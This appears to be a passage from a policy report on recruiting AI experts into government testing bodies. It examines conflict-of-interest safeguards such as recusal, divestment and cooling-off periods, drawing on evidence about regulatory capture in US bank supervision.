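Exchanges can also send government staff to companies. Defense Department staff can work at a company on their government salary, and must then serve the government for twice as long as they were away, according to the department's *PPTE Information Paper* (2025). These officials bring back recent knowledge without owning a stake in the company, though some may hope for a job there later.

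The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, announced the Tech Force in December 2025. It planned to hire about 1,000 people a year, mostly young engineers, and to draw their managers from partner companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, which would place them on unpaid leave. Technology companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments. Federal law bans outside pay for government work, but the Justice Department advised in March 2026 that the managers' shares could generally keep vesting during their leave. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), an opinion by the department's Office of Legal Counsel, reasoned that the company had awarded the shares for earlier work and would treat staff on other kinds of leave the same way.

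The opinion assumed that recruits would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their employer. It also assumed that the employer was a large, publicly traded company with a varied business, and it did not cover start-ups or executives' pay. Google fits that description, but Anthropic, which was still preparing to sell shares to the public in November, does not.

By May 2026 the Tech Force had hired 180 to 200 people, but only 10 had started work, and three or four company managers were joining. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) notes that the administration had pushed out almost 20,000 technology employees the year before. Even a full intake might do little to improve AI assessment. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* says the programme seems to concentrate on modernising old computer systems, and recommends that it also evaluate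 AI models.

Detachment 201 lets technology executives serve in the Army Reserve while keeping their jobs. In June 2025 the Army commissioned the first four as lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer. Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually* (2025) reported that the Army had not yet decided what projects they would work on. A year later the Army commissioned three more. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), the first group had advised on munitions supply chains, on adapting self-driving technology for military robots and on placing software developers in operational units. None of these projects involved judging what frontier models can do.

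Emergency teams are still a proposal. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) suggests preparing groups of AI experts whom the US government could take on secondment if a crisis forced it to adopt AI quickly. Such a team might have helped when Mythos arrived. But security clearances typically take two to six months, so the government would have to vet the experts in advance and decide who would pay them, how long they would stay and which ethics rules would apply. Under the Defense Department's existing exchange, their companies would pay them and each assignment would last at least three months. Vaintrob also warns that a government without experienced staff is more vulnerable to private influence. Offices without such staff would be the least able to question an emergency team's advice, so the team would have the most influence there.

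### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns, whom the White House removed as CAISI's director in April 2026, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining. According to other accounts, Burns held the post for four days.

The department gave little explanation. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Transformer attributed the decision partly to hostility to Anthropic. That motive is plausible given the company's lawsuit, but the department did not give it as a reason.

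A conflict of interest would have been a legitimate concern. Under the impartiality rule described in Office of Government Ethics guidance, officials may have to stay out of matters involving a recent employer, normally for a year after leaving. Burns might have needed special permission to handle Anthropic's models in the month the company announced Mythos Preview. Staying away from one company's models would take away a large part of a director's job, whereas a junior tester can pass them to a colleague.

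### Evidence from bank supervision

Staff have moved between American banks and their regulators for decades, so banking offers some evidence on whether such moves lead to capture. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used CVs from a professional networking site to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators at the Federal Reserve, other federal agencies and state regulators. From one of the paper's charts, the economist John Cochrane (2014) estimated that about 10 percent of the sample moved between regulators and industry each year.

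Lucca and colleagues considered two explanations for these moves. Regulators might go easy on banks in return for jobs, in which case strict enforcement should make them less attractive to hire. Or banks might hire them for their knowledge of complicated rules, which is worth more when enforcement is strict. The researchers compared enforcement across states and found that more people left regulation during strict periods, and even more entered it. The departures fit the second explanation better.

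They also found that regulators were getting worse at keeping staff. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest. The researchers warned that restricting moves between regulators and banks could make it even harder to attract able people.

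These results weaken the case that regulators commonly trade leniency for jobs, but they are totals, so some individual examiners could still have done so. David Lucca, a co-author, also worked at the New York Fed, which regulates banks. A larger limitation is that people can adopt an industry's outlook without expecting anything in return.

David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, found signs of this at the New York Fed in 2009. Its president, William Dudley, had asked him to study how the bank had supervised Wall Street before the financial crisis. Beim's team could ask anyone anything, and its confidential 27-page report described a culture of groupthink, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014). CU Times (2014) quotes a supervisor who told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in." Supervisors are unlikely to earn a job offer in three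 weeks, so the remark suggests that the office's culture was the cause. But the report drew on interviews at one institution and could not show how much the deference had changed decisions.

Some of those interviewed blamed the deference on supervisors' lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. People who know the business are harder to intimidate, so hiring them could reduce capture, but they can also bring the industry's outlook with them. The *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) observed that recruits from banks brought valuable experience but could need time to develop "a supervisory perspective". The New York Fed's supervision group was growing by 18 percent, and several of its senior managers also had no supervisory background.

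Beim had advised the New York Fed in 1997 to monitor banks continuously and spend more time understanding their businesses. If the Fed followed this advice, closer contact did not prevent the deference he found twelve years later. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies could become deferential too.

As in banking, AI firms can pay more than the state and know more about their own operations. But capture may be a greater danger in AI, partly because testers have only a few leading developers to work for afterwards, while bank examiners have many banks. AISI staff also have more reason to avoid offending companies, because they depend on the companies' goodwill for access, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. But AISI cannot fine a company or close it down, so its testers have less leniency to trade. The finding about strict enforcement may not apply to AI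 at all, because most AI testing still has no enforcement behind it.

### Comparing the safeguards

Recusal can remove a conflict of interest but leave the person's expertise unused. Army technology chief Alex Miller told DefenseScoop that Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, one of the first four executives in Detachment 201, "cannot deal with any program AI, anything" as a reservist. Sankar had instead helped with managing talent. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) found no clear requirement to stay out of defence business when the unit began, so the rules seem to have tightened since then. The Next Web reports that the Democracy Defenders Fund has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments.

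In AI testing, a strict recusal rule would bar people from evaluating rivals' models as well as their own company's, because a harsh verdict on a rival could help their employer. A looser rule can miss some conflicts of interest, as Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter to Mike Obadal, an Army nominee who planned to keep shares in the weapons maker Anduril. She said some Army work could affect the company without meeting the narrow legal definition of a matter that requires recusal. Broad advice on AI policy could raise the same problem. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" at the time, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

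Agencies could require new staff to sell their company shares, and some already forbid employees to own stock in any firm they regulate, according to *Employees Entering Government*. But employees usually cannot sell shares that have not vested, so they would have to give them up. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, considers that "unworkable" for recruitment (Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*). Tech Force salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 are high for junior government staff but would not make up for a senior engineer's lost shares. An agency could avoid part of the problem by hiring people who had already left their companies, but their knowledge would be less current. Divestment also would not change a person's friendships or opinions.

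Cooling-off periods before someone starts work suit AI poorly because the person's knowledge would go out of date during the wait. Limits on contact with former employers have a similar drawback. *Employees Entering Government* describes an older ethics pledge that generally barred appointees from meeting former employers unless other parties took part. Such a rule would prevent private lobbying, but it would also prevent the quick technical calls that made the appointee worth hiring.

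A waiting period after government service does less harm, since the state has already used the person's knowledge, though it may deter recruits. PBS reports that Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. Under such a ban in AI, someone who had tested models from every leading developer could never work for any of them. A ban of a year or two would be easier to accept and would still make it harder for companies to reward a favourable assessment with an immediate job.

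Hiring from several companies and universities makes recusal more practical. When a former OpenAI researcher has to step aside from a test, a colleague from elsewhere can run it. Mixed hiring also exposes officials to disagreements between companies that they would not hear about from a single adviser. People from rival AI companies may still share assumptions about how important the technology is, so AISI's recruits from universities, nonprofits and the intelligence services help to check those assumptions. Defense One, citing Wired, reported that Sankar helped recruit the other three executives in Detachment 201 and that the Army had made no open call for candidates. Mixed hiring also requires enough staff. CAISI is much smaller than AISI, so it loses a larger share of its expertise each time someone has to step aside.
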